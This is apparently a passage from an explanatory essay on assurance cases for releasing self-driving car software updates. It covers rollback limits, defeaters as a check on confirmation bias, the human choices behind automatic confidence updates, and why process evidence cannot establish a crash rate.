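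Even if all 40 cars in a rehearsal return to version 13, the failure rate could still be as high as 7.2%, or about 290 cars in the whole fleet, so the claim allows cars to stay parked. The developer should repeat the rehearsal after each change to the maps. Returning to version 13 would also bring back its weakness at closed ramps, so any reversal has to include a ban on freeway driving.

If these answers hold up, the case supports releasing version 14 in stages and stopping at set limits. It does not support a figure for deaths, and any doubt about version 13's case carries over to version 14. If a defeater remains unanswered, the developer can narrow the claim, for example to dry roads, or delay the release.

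### Does writing a case encourage confirmation bias?

A developer writes an assurance case to justify a product it wants to sell, so its engineers may look for evidence in favour and stop when they have enough. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that some teams draw up the diagram to document decisions they have already made. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that UL 4600 also leaves the developer to define what "safe" means as well as show that the product achieves it.

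Bloomfield and colleagues accept that personal bias can affect a case, and they address this by having engineers list defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. Engineers keep unresolved defeaters visible and may write a counter-case to try to refute the claim. At two workshops, outside experts looked for defeaters in the templates Bloomfield and colleagues had written.

This is a good answer if the people looking for defeaters gain nothing from the release and can delay it. Otherwise, the developer can list weak objections and answer them all. A written defeater would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4o update only if the company had been required to resolve it before release.

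### Does automatic updating hide human judgement?

People chose the threshold, the size of the penalty and the number of frames in each group, so a display that shows 96% belief in a claim is less objective than it looks. In the cone example, a frame counts as a violation only when the model misses at least half of the cones, so a model that missed four out of ten in every frame would never cause a violation. Belief in the claim about its performance would keep rising, even though it was finding 60% of cones instead of the 96% measured in tests.

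Defenders of these methods keep a role for people. Picardi and colleagues do not expect the assessment of a change to be automatic, and Cheng and colleagues leave major revisions of the argument to engineers. Herd and Heinemann argue that their method makes judgement easier to examine, because an auditor can trace each change in confidence to the data behind it. They suggest recording every decision and acting only on drops in confidence that last for a set period.

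A recorded threshold is easier to challenge than an unrecorded opinion, but it may still be wrong, and an engineer who sees thousands of automatic updates may stop questioning the settings. The developer can let software withdraw a claim automatically, because a mistaken withdrawal only reduces service. A person should decide when to restore the claim or relax a threshold, and should give a reason that others can review.

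### Can evidence about a process limit the failure rate?

An audit can show that engineers separated the training and test data, checked the labels and approved the release properly, but not how often the car will crash. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a case relying on compliance with a recognised framework uses that compliance as a proxy for acceptable safety.

Paterson and colleagues' method already requires both kinds of evidence, test results and records of the process, and they distinguish its claims about safety from its claims about reliability. The records also show whether the test results deserve trust. Without the records, nobody could tell whether version 14 passed its 3,000 scenarios on the first attempt or the twentieth.

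Process evidence can justify more confidence that an update has not made the car worse, especially if earlier updates made in the same way turned out well, but the objection is right that it cannot establish a crash rate. The developer should name the measurements behind each numerical limit in a case, and a claim without such measurements should not contain a number.
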